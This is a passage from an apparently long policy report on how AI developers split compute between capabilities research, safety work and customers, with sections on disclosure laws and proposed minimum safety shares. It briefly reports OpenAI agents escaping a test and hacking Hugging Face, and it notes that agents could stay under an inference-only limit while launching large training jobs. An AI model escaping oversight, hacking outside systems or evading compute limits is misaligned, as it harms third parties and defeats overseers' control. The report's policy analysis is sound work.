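A 26% share of the work and a 12% share of the compute can both be right. If both figures used the same definition and period, AI-led work would have used about two-fifths as much compute per unit of work as the rest (12 ÷ 26 compared with 88 ÷ 74). That is plausible if people still directed the largest training runs. But the compute figure is for July and the work figure is for August, and Claude's role was growing so quickly that one month's growth could explain some of the gap.

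The 12% also depends on which compute Anthropic attributes to an agent. Suppose an agent uses 1 unit of inference to write code and then starts experiments that use 11 units. AI-driven research used 12 units if the experiments count and 1 unit if they don't. Similarly, if a limit on agents' compute covered only their own inference, agents could stay well below it while starting very large training jobs.

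### The earlier proposal to report compute by stage

In March 2026, six months before Anthropic's publication, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Metric 12 is the distribution of compute, measured in FLOP, across seven uses:

- pre-training
- mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training
- post-training
- evaluation
- experimentation
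- internal inference
- external deployment, or external inference.

Comparing internal with external inference is meant to separate automation from growth. Suppose a developer uses 10 units of compute for internal inference and 40 for external inference. If the company triples in size and nothing else changes, it will use 30 and 120, and the ratio will still be 1 to 4. If internal inference instead reaches 90 while external inference reaches 120, growth explains only 30 of the 90 units. The most obvious reason for the other 60 is that agents are doing more of the developer's work.

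Chan and colleagues warn that better efficiency can also change the ratio. If engineers halved the compute needed to serve customers, the developer in the example would use 30 units internally and 60 externally. The ratio would double even though its researchers were working as before. A chip shortage could also raise the ratio if the company limited its customers' use of compute but not its own staff's. This is a real possibility at Anthropic, where demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity.

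Anthropic's figures do not fully cover any of the seven categories. The 12% is closest to internal inference, but it may include experiments that agents started, and it leaves out agents that work for the sales or legal department. The total excludes external deployment. The figures therefore cannot be used to calculate the ratio that Chan and colleagues consider informative, and one week of data would not show how that ratio grows.

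Metric 12 has no category for safety, so it would not have produced the 6% figure either. To answer both questions, a developer would have to label each job by stage and by purpose.

Labeling compute by stage is easier than labeling it by purpose. Chan and colleagues suggest that one program could tag the jobs that researchers submit to a cluster and another could tag the logs of internal agents and chats. A program can probably recognize a pre-training run from its size and code. It would have more trouble telling whether an experiment on how models reason was meant to make them safer or more capable, since the code might be identical.

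Chan and colleagues rate metric 12 as moderately to highly feasible but highly sensitive. They suggest that governments could collect the data confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Anthropic avoided much of the sensitivity by publishing percentages without amounts, but a percentage can move in the opposite direction from the amount it represents. If R&D compute doubled while the safety share fell from 6% to 4%, safety researchers would have a third more compute than before.

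### Safety's share of all compute

Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute can't be estimated by multiplying the 6% by the share of compute spending that went to something other than paying customers. Anthropic's prospectus implies that this second share was at least 73% in the first half of 2026, which would give 4.4%, but that figure is not a minimum or a maximum for safety's share either.

The calculation needs R&D's share of all compute, *r*:

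safety's share of all compute = 6% × *r*

The 73% could be higher than *r*, because it includes free users and staff outside R&D, or lower, because it is only a minimum. The prospectus figure also covers January through June, while the safety estimate covers a week in July. And the prospectus figure is in dollars, so if safety researchers tended to use older, cheaper chips, their share of the dollars would be smaller than their share of the chip-hours.

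Safety work as Anthropic defined it used at most about 6% of all compute that week, because R&D compute cannot exceed total compute. Estimating a minimum requires an assumption about how much compute free users and other staff used. If they used no more than the 15% supposed earlier, which left R&D with 58%, safety work used at least 3.5%. The likely range is therefore about 3.5% to 6%, provided that the July week resembled the first half of the year and that the unit makes little difference.

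Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill averaged about $750 million a week from July through September. The safety work could have cost at most roughly 6% of that, or $45 million, in an average week. It probably cost less during July 13–20, because R&D took only part of the bill and spending was rising through the year. None of these figures includes the classifiers or the research that serves both purposes.

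### Is 6% a good measure of effort?

According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions against reading the 6% as its total effort on safety, because safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A small team can study a model's internal workings or design a test for deception without a large cluster.

Suppose a developer has 200 safety researchers and 800 capabilities researchers, and each capabilities researcher uses four times as much compute as each safety researcher. Safety then takes 200 ÷ (200 + 3,200), or 5.9%, of the compute. A developer with only 6% of its researchers on safety could report about the same figure if all its researchers used equal amounts.

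Staff numbers would help distinguish these cases. Chan and colleagues propose publishing the number of researchers on each team as a separate metric, and note that personnel departments already record staff by role. A company could still misclassify people, but presenting a capabilities team of several hundred as safety researchers would be harder than relabeling some compute jobs.

OpenAI's Superalignment team also used little compute, but people familiar with its work said this was because the company refused its requests. The 6% share could mean that Anthropic's safety researchers had all the chips they wanted or that they were waiting for more. To tell which, we would need to know what share of their requests Anthropic granted.

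The choice of week could matter as much as the definition. Suppose safety work uses a steady 6 units a week and other R&D normally uses 94, so safety's share is 6%. If a large training run adds 50 units, the share falls to 4%. If a run has just finished and other R&D drops to 54 units, it rises to 10%. Safety compute can also jump, such as when a team tests a new model shortly before its release. Measuring the share over a whole quarter would smooth out much of this variation. If a developer can measure only one week, an outsider could at least choose it at random.

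Some of these objections matter less for a rule that limits capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need very little compute as negligible, which is reasonable when the aim is to control the large experiments that speed up AI progress. Doing the same in a measure of safety effort would be a serious mistake, because some of the most useful safety work needs very little compute.

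### Counting publications

Outsiders can also estimate a developer's interest in safety from its publications. They collect the titles of its papers and blog posts, have a language model sort them into safety, capabilities and other work, and calculate the safety share for each year. Anyone can repeat the count, and it can cover several companies over many years, whereas Anthropic's compute estimate covers one company for one week.

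But a publication count only covers what companies choose to make public, and they have a commercial reason to keep capabilities research secret. Suppose a developer completes 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects in a year. If it publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capabilities projects, safety makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its projects. If it later announces more products on the same blog, safety's share of its publications will fall even if its research doesn't change.

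Comparing companies by publication count is even less reliable. Anthropic publishes some of its alignment research on a separate website, so a count based on its main research page would miss it. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with frontier language models, which lowers the safety share of its papers. Counting titles also gives a short note the same weight as a year-long project. The 6% figure has serious definitional problems, but it does measure how a scarce resource, compute, was allocated. Publication counts are better at showing which safety topics a company works on than how much it invests in them.

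### Other developers and outside checks

OpenAI's Sam Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a similar estimate of the safety share of its research compute. If they did, the figures would not be comparable unless all the companies used the same rules for counting mixed research and classifiers. In the example above, the safety share is 6% under Anthropic's rule and 16% under a more generous one. Anthropic describes its measurements as a prototype and acknowledges that comparisons between developers would need common methods and independent checks.

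In November, Lifland went further and called for regular reports that separate AI R&D, safety R&D and external inference, with outside auditors to verify them. External inference is the largest gap in Anthropic's figures, and reporting it would let readers compare the compute used for research with the compute used to serve customers.

Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would monitor metrics such as these. The public may still not see the evidence, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative in its November assessment. But an evaluator could sample jobs from the week in July, label them without seeing Anthropic's labels, and report how often its labels matched Anthropic's. Publishing that rate would not reveal what any of the jobs were.

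Anthropic hopes to continue publishing these data, and it expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down. They may change quickly even without an agreement. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from less than 1% to 26% in six months, so the 12% figure for AI-driven research was probably out of date when Anthropic published it.

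## What laws and official agreements require developers to report

As of early December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to report how it divides its compute among training, research and serving customers. Anthropic published its July estimate voluntarily. The EU comes closest by requiring developers to document how much computation went into training each model. California, New York and Illinois use training compute to decide which companies and models their laws cover, but don't require companies to report it. Securities law requires only broad expense lines, such as those in Anthropic's accounts.

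### The European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. A company that puts such a model on the EU market must write technical documentation and keep it current. It must hand the documents over if asked by a national authority or by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. There is no regular filing date, and the public does not see the documents. DWT's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) contrasts this with California, where developers publish their reports.

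Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to include three facts about compute: the computing resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk," the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still provide the Annex XI documentation. The Code's Model Documentation Form defines the three items more precisely. The AI Office can get the training total to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude. The form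 also has an entry for the compute needed for a sample inference task, such as generating 100,000 tokens.

That last entry measures a model's efficiency, not how much inference the developer does. If generating 100,000 tokens takes 5 × 10^16 FLOP, a developer that generates 100 billion tokens a day would use about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP on inference in a year, and one that generates a trillion would use ten times as much. Both would enter the same number on the form, which has no entry for tokens generated.

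The Commission's guidelines, also from July 2025, define which computation counts toward the training total. Developers should include computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, but not tests that only measure the model. They can calculate the total from their hardware (chips × hours × peak speed × utilization) or from the size of the model and the number of tokens it processed in training. Since the total covers one model, it leaves out abandoned models and most exploratory experiments.

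If the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on further duties to assess and reduce the risk. Developers that signed the Code's safety chapter also promised to give appropriate resources, including compute, to the staff who manage these risks. The chapter doesn't specify how much, so a developer could argue that almost any amount was appropriate.

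These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can now demand the total training compute for a new model and punish a company that refuses. Even if it did this for every model a company sells, it would learn only the compute used for the final runs, which Epoch AI estimates was about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

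### California's SB 53

California's law has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers," which the National Law Review describes as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large frontier developers" and have more duties.

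Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outside evaluators took part. They must separately publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage these risks. Developers do not have to disclose training compute in either document.

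Large developers also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. *SB 53* exempts these summaries from the state's public records law. This reporting requirement is the only duty in the law that deals directly with internal use. A developer could meet it by describing the risk from its research agents without disclosing what share of its compute they use.

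Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

California's law depends on whether a developer has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, but nobody has to report that figure. Each developer decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and outsiders can check only with estimates. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. But the department can only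 recommend changes. An analysis by the California Assembly notes that legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation, so changing the threshold requires new legislation.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the general approach of SB 53, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. The report calls SB 53 a first step and says California should respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Figures for internal inference would be especially useful for that response.

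A developer could already make a promise about compute legally enforceable by writing it into its safety framework, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. If OpenAI had put its 20% pledge in such a framework, the attorney general could have asked for the records. As it was, five senators asked the company for a letter about the pledge. A developer could still amend its framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons. The risk of a fine also gives cautious companies a good reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks.

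### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's approach. All three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Like California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model by its training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

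The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that New York has already opened registration for large developers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. These incident reports do not cover how developers use their chips.

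Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits would give an outsider a regular reason to look at a developer's internal records. However, the law does not define safety research or set a compute allocation for the auditor to check. An auditor would probably need to examine compute only if a developer's framework made a commitment about it, and would then have to judge what each job was for, as Anthropic's staff did in July.

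### A California bill that would require the split

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards in November. Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Governor Gavin Newsom then planned an executive order to help state agencies put new AI rules into effect faster.

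On December 7, California state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would require large frontier developers to publish monthly figures on how they split compute between risk mitigation, R&D and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. An independent party would verify the figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that the bill would also limit compute for AI R&D and set minimum spending on safety and security. He endorses the bill but says that a year earlier he would have feared poor implementation.

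The three categories would include the customer share that Anthropic's one-week estimate left out. But some uses, such as agents that work for the sales department, don't clearly belong to any of them. The bill is only a proposal, and legislators may change it considerably.

### Federal rules that never took hold

The US government came close to collecting some of this information in 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about training any model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any very large computing cluster they acquired. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defense.

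In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making this reporting quarterly. A company would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations, and any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, that it had or planned within six months. A cluster of that size needs about 50,000 H100s if speed is measured at 8-bit precision, or about 100,000 at 16-bit. The department would then have sent the company questions, including some about safety tests and model security.

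The cluster reports would have been more useful for studying compute allocation, because they would have given the government the total computing power at each large site. But many would probably have come from the cloud companies that rent chips to developers, and would not have shown which developer was using a site or for what.

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department finalized its rule. No federal rule has since required developers to report their training compute or how they allocate compute.

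Federal policy since then has mostly concerned access to models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). An executive order on June 2 asked AI companies for early access, with a voluntary review of up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). Testing a finished model can show what it is able to do, but not how much compute went to the experiments behind it or to safety research.

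The government kept the framework for these reviews private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, August 2026). In September, a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The public cannot tell whether the framework includes questions about compute.

In October, a new federal task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). As with the state incident rules, officials could learn from these reports what a model did, but not how many chips its developer uses for training, inference or research.

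### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
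2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It had no deadlines at first, but in early December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

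The Accord's four commitments don't set an amount or share of compute for safety research or require a company to report one, so a company could satisfy the whole Accord while cutting its alignment researchers' compute in half. An auditor might still ask about other compute. For instance, if a company's controls include a model that monitors its agents, the auditor could reasonably ask whether the monitor has enough chips to check every action. But that compute is for a safeguard, and the answer would go to the board committee.

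### How much a training total can reveal

Even where these laws involve compute, they depend on the amount used to train one model. That seemed more sensible when the most capable models also took the most compute to train. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He added that outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

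The counting rule doesn't explain this. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. California counts compute in a similar way, so most of the year's Claude models were apparently not "frontier models" under SB 53, and Anthropic would not have had to publish transparency reports for them.

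This doesn't necessarily put Anthropic outside the law. A single model above 10^26 makes a company a frontier developer, even if it never releases that model. A reply to the LessWrong post points out that Kaplan wrote "most," so the largest Claude models may have used more. In that case Anthropic would still have to publish a framework and report on internal risks, but the duties that apply to individual models would not cover its models below the threshold.

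The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would count as posing systemic risk in the EU but would not be a frontier model in California. Kaplan's statement does not show how many models fall between the two thresholds, since Anthropic also said that many used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. The EU would still require documentation for models below its threshold.

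The two counting rules can also give different totals for the same model. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data. The EU total is 1.1 × 10^26. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that its total is 9 × 10^25, just under California's threshold. A developer could also train a very large model, keep it for internal use, and train a smaller one on its outputs. California would require a transparency report for the large model only if the developer released it.

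The problem seems to affect OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Assuming 25% utilization and the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, training GPT-4.5 took about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-5 very likely took less. A threshold based on training compute could therefore cover an older model but miss its successor.

A run at the threshold also costs little compared with what these companies now spend. At 25% utilization and $2 per H100-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million, or roughly two days of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. Over the range of prices and utilization used earlier, it is between one and five days. A developer could train five models with 8 × 10^25 FLOP each, 4 × 10^26 in total, without any of them crossing California's threshold.

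A lower threshold would cover more models, but a training total would still not show how much compute goes to customers, research agents or safety work. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have discussed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before post-training. It tracks the strength of the underlying model without depending on how much compute produced it. Kaplan warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning, where models acquire many of their skills. Pretraining loss may be a better trigger for safety rules than FLOP, but regulators would learn even less from it about what compute is used for.

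### Coverage by use

The table shows which amounts of compute a developer has to report under each instrument. "Confidential" means that only officials receive the figure.

| Instrument | Training of a finished model | Experiments | Safety research | Internal inference | External inference | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Confidential, on request | No | No | No | No total; compute for a sample task is confidential | No |
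| California SB 53 | No | No | No | No; risk summaries only | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Federal review of new models (voluntary) | Terms unpublished | Terms unpublished | Terms unpublished | Terms unpublished | Terms unpublished | Terms unpublished |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
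| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 (never in force) | Confidential, quarterly, for runs above 10^26 | No | No | No | No | Confidential, for very large clusters |

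## Proposals for minimum compute shares and a model of who should pay

The laws in force don't tell AI developers how to divide their compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argues that the US government should set rules for this. Lifland, Dean and Larsen all write for the group. The paper's proposals followed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

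### Minimum shares for customers and safety

Under the proposal, each frontier developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it makes public. At most 5% would remain for capabilities research, including training runs, experiments and research agents. The group offers these numbers as examples. The table compares them with the little that Anthropic's figures show about its split.

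| Use | Proposed share of all compute | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving outside customers | At least 70% | At most 27% for paying customers, January–June |
| Safety research | At least 25%, starting near 5% | Roughly 3.5% to 6% in one July week, by a narrow definition |
| Capabilities research | At most 5% | Not disclosed |

Even if another 10% of Anthropic's compute went to free users and counted toward the minimum, the company would have to nearly double the share it uses to serve external users.

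The customer minimum is meant to let companies keep earning money. A limit on research frees many chips, and the obvious way to use them is to sell inference on existing models. The group proposes the other minimum, for safety research, because some of that research needs a great deal of compute. Either minimum could slow AI development on its own if the government set it high enough.

A developer could try to do research with the compute it reports as serving customers. For example, it could have an outside company generate synthetic data or rollouts with its model, then buy the results. It could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The group would therefore have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on anything that customers' use produces.

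The AI Futures Project treats minimum shares as one of several options. A simpler one is a temporary pause, which the government could impose by requiring companies to use 100% of their compute for customers. Another would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. Once it is practical, the group would prefer a ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, estimated by outside assessors.

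### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

Because safety research is hard to distinguish from capabilities research, the group would require developers to publish the results and code of everything they run on the safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

Full publication could make the safety research worse, though, because a company would hesitate to run experiments on its best models if it then had to reveal how they worked. The group would therefore allow some exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask an auditor for further exceptions. It would start with a minimum share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the rules seemed to work.

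A company that publishes its capabilities work gives up its private advantage, but the work can still speed up AI development. If a safety team publishes a better way to train models, every developer can use it. The group allows for this by assuming that safety research on 25% of a company's compute would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on capabilities research.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

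Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI development. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are helping to build their successors. The second is that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable and just as misaligned. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

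### Objections to binding shares

If American companies slow down alone, Chinese companies may overtake them. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models and using American algorithms. The US could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. American companies also can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. These replies are reasonable, but they justify only a limited delay. The group itself thinks the US can gain at most a year or so without an agreement with China.

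Companies could also relabel capabilities research to avoid the limits. Westover and Sheffield point out that a regulator could prevent this by counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer to exempt some activities, so that companies can use the compute for safety and outsiders can learn what the models can do. They would consider dropping the exemptions for safety research and product development if those proved too hard to judge.

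The AI Futures Project also concedes that a constant share would slow development at the wrong stage. Most of the extra time would come while AI is still relatively weak, whereas the group would rather have it later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with alignment. A risk ceiling would handle this better, but it depends on the judgment of assessors. Companies could pressure them, and a hostile government could abuse their discretion. With a compute share, it is easier to see whether a government is treating every company equally.

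A developer could also promise a larger safety share once its models reach a certain capability level. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes giving 25% of compute to safety at a score of 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% figure comes from the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety, which is a weak basis for an AI rule. ptd also admits that the commitment would not be enough.

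The government may also lack the legal power to impose such shares. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, a reader objected that no existing US statute explicitly mentions compute allocation and that the emergency laws most likely to apply have never been used to slow a technology. The group accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress to act, but suggests that state laws or agreements between companies could be enough for others. The California bill introduced in December would be one such state law.

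### Gan's three shares

Extra safety compute has to come from somewhere. The AI Futures Project would take it from capabilities research, along with the extra compute for customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether customers should give up compute for safety instead. In Gan's model, a single developer divides its compute between capabilities research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*):

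*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

The model covers the period from the full automation of coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. At "full speed," the developer uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and takes 18 months to cross this period. The speed at which capability, *F*, advances is

pace = φ(*F*) × (*x* × *K*)^ε

Here *K* is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months. The productivity of research, φ(*F*), rises tenfold over the period as better models help with the work. The elasticity, ε, measures how strongly research compute affects the pace of research. If ε is one half, halving the research share slows research to √0.5, or about 71%, of its former pace.

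Gan calculates that the slower developer finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. It would take about 25½ months at 71% of full speed throughout, but it reaches the later stages when it has more chips.

The same equations give a rough estimate of the effect of the AI Futures Project's minimums. Cutting capabilities research from 50% to 5% of compute would reduce the pace to 32% of its previous level. If a fifth of the safety compute also acts as capabilities research, as the group assumes, the pace would be about 44% and the developer would finish after about 28 months, a delay of ten months. In a later version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover.

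### How extra safety compute lowers the risk

The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The risk each month is

risk = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*)

The first term, *h*, is the danger of using a model of a given capability for a month. The second, *k*, is the danger of each step to a more capable model, so it doesn't depend on how long the step takes. *S* is safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. If the monthly risks add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed, *H* is 1.39, which gives a 75% probability of catastrophe.

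Safety research adds to *S*, but with diminishing returns. Half of the learning at full speed needs no separate compute, for instance because the developer learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Taking the extra compute from customers leaves the pace of research unchanged, while taking it from research slows development and gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. But slower development also means more months of exposure to the models already in use, and customers wait longer for better ones.

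Gan compares the two options by how much service customers lose. In the main case, they can lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. These services also have diminishing returns to compute, so an 11.5% loss corresponds to a 22% cut in customers' compute, from 45% of the total to 35.2%.

| Rule | Capabilities research | Safety | Customers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
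| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, two stages | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Customers pay, twelve stages | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

All three customer-funded rules take the same amount of service from customers, so the fall from 57.7% to 51.0% comes entirely from timing. Knowledge gained early reduces all the risk that comes after it. Customers also lose less by giving up compute early, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with.

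The case for early safety compute depends on whether research on weak models helps with strong ones. Gan's main case assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its results never go out of date. But Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. The AI Futures Project similarly expects time to be more valuable once AI can help with the research. Gan finds that raising safety's share relative to customers' over time could make sense only if safety research became at least 3.2 times as productive over the period. An increase that large seems plausible if capable AI does much of the alignment work.

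### What the risk figures assume

Gan took the 75% from a worked example in which the AI Futures Project chose numbers "for the sake of example." The same example gives 40% as the risk under careful regulation. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and uses it to calculate how much safety research reduces risk. The fall to 58% or 51% therefore follows partly from an assumption that safety research works well.

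If safety research were only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers were the same, the risk would be 97.9% at full speed and 96.8% under a nearly identical customer-funded rule. The main case also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the top of the scale. If the danger continues at full strength, the same rule reduces the risk only from 99.98% to 99.25%.

With a lower starting risk of 25%, the constant rule reduces the risk to 16.3% and the twelve-stage rule reduces it to 13.8%. The choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from research stays the same, because it depends on how much risk each option removes relative to the other.

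### Should customers or research pay?

Whether safety compute should come from customers or research depends first on whether the research chips can serve customers at the end of the period. If they all can, customers' share rises from 45% when research runs at full speed to 95%. Slowing research would postpone that increase, so in the main case it is better to take safety compute from customers. If none of the chips can serve customers, a delay matters much less and research is the better source. The best constant rule then uses 40.7% for research, 14.3% for safety and 45% for customers, and the risk falls to 54.8%. Anthropic's prospectus supports both possibilities, since it describes the company's compute as a fungible pool but warns that some of it might be poorly suited to changed needs.

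The developer's research share can override this. When capabilities research takes more than about 64% of compute, research is the less harmful source even if customers could use every released chip. Removing one percentage point from research causes a delay of 0.09 months at a 65% share, compared with 0.11 at 50%, because a point is a smaller part of a larger research budget. When research takes less than 42%, customers are the less harmful source even if they could use none of the released chips.

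Other assumptions can reverse the answer too:

- **The effect of compute on research.** Research should pay if ε is below 0.31, and customers should pay if it is above 0.85. Tadepalli's model of Anthropic's research used 0.45, which is between the two.
- **How quickly extra service loses value.** Gan assumes that its value grows with the square root of the amount. If it grows with the fourth root, research should pay. Short-run data on how customers respond to token prices suggest that the value may level off even faster.
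- **How much safety research depends on compute.** If nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated chips, extra safety compute achieves little, while a slowdown gives all the learning more time. Research should then pay.
- **How much customers can lose.** Above a loss of about 30% of their services, each further cut hurts them so much that research is the cheaper source.

The length of the period matters much less. Varying it from 9 to 36 months doesn't change the answer.

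Suppose that none of the released chips can serve customers. Under the twelve-stage rules, allowing cuts to research as well as to customers then lowers the risk by another 0.9 percentage points when research has 50% of compute, and by another 8.5 points when it has 65%. A regulator that mistook one developer for the other could therefore choose the wrong source of compute and miss most of the available benefit.

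### Which side of 64%?

The available estimates don't settle whether developers are above or below the 64% line.

| Developer and period | Estimate | What it includes | Side of the 64% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 65% to 74% | All R&D, including safety | Probably above |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Half to two-thirds | All R&D, including safety | Probably below |
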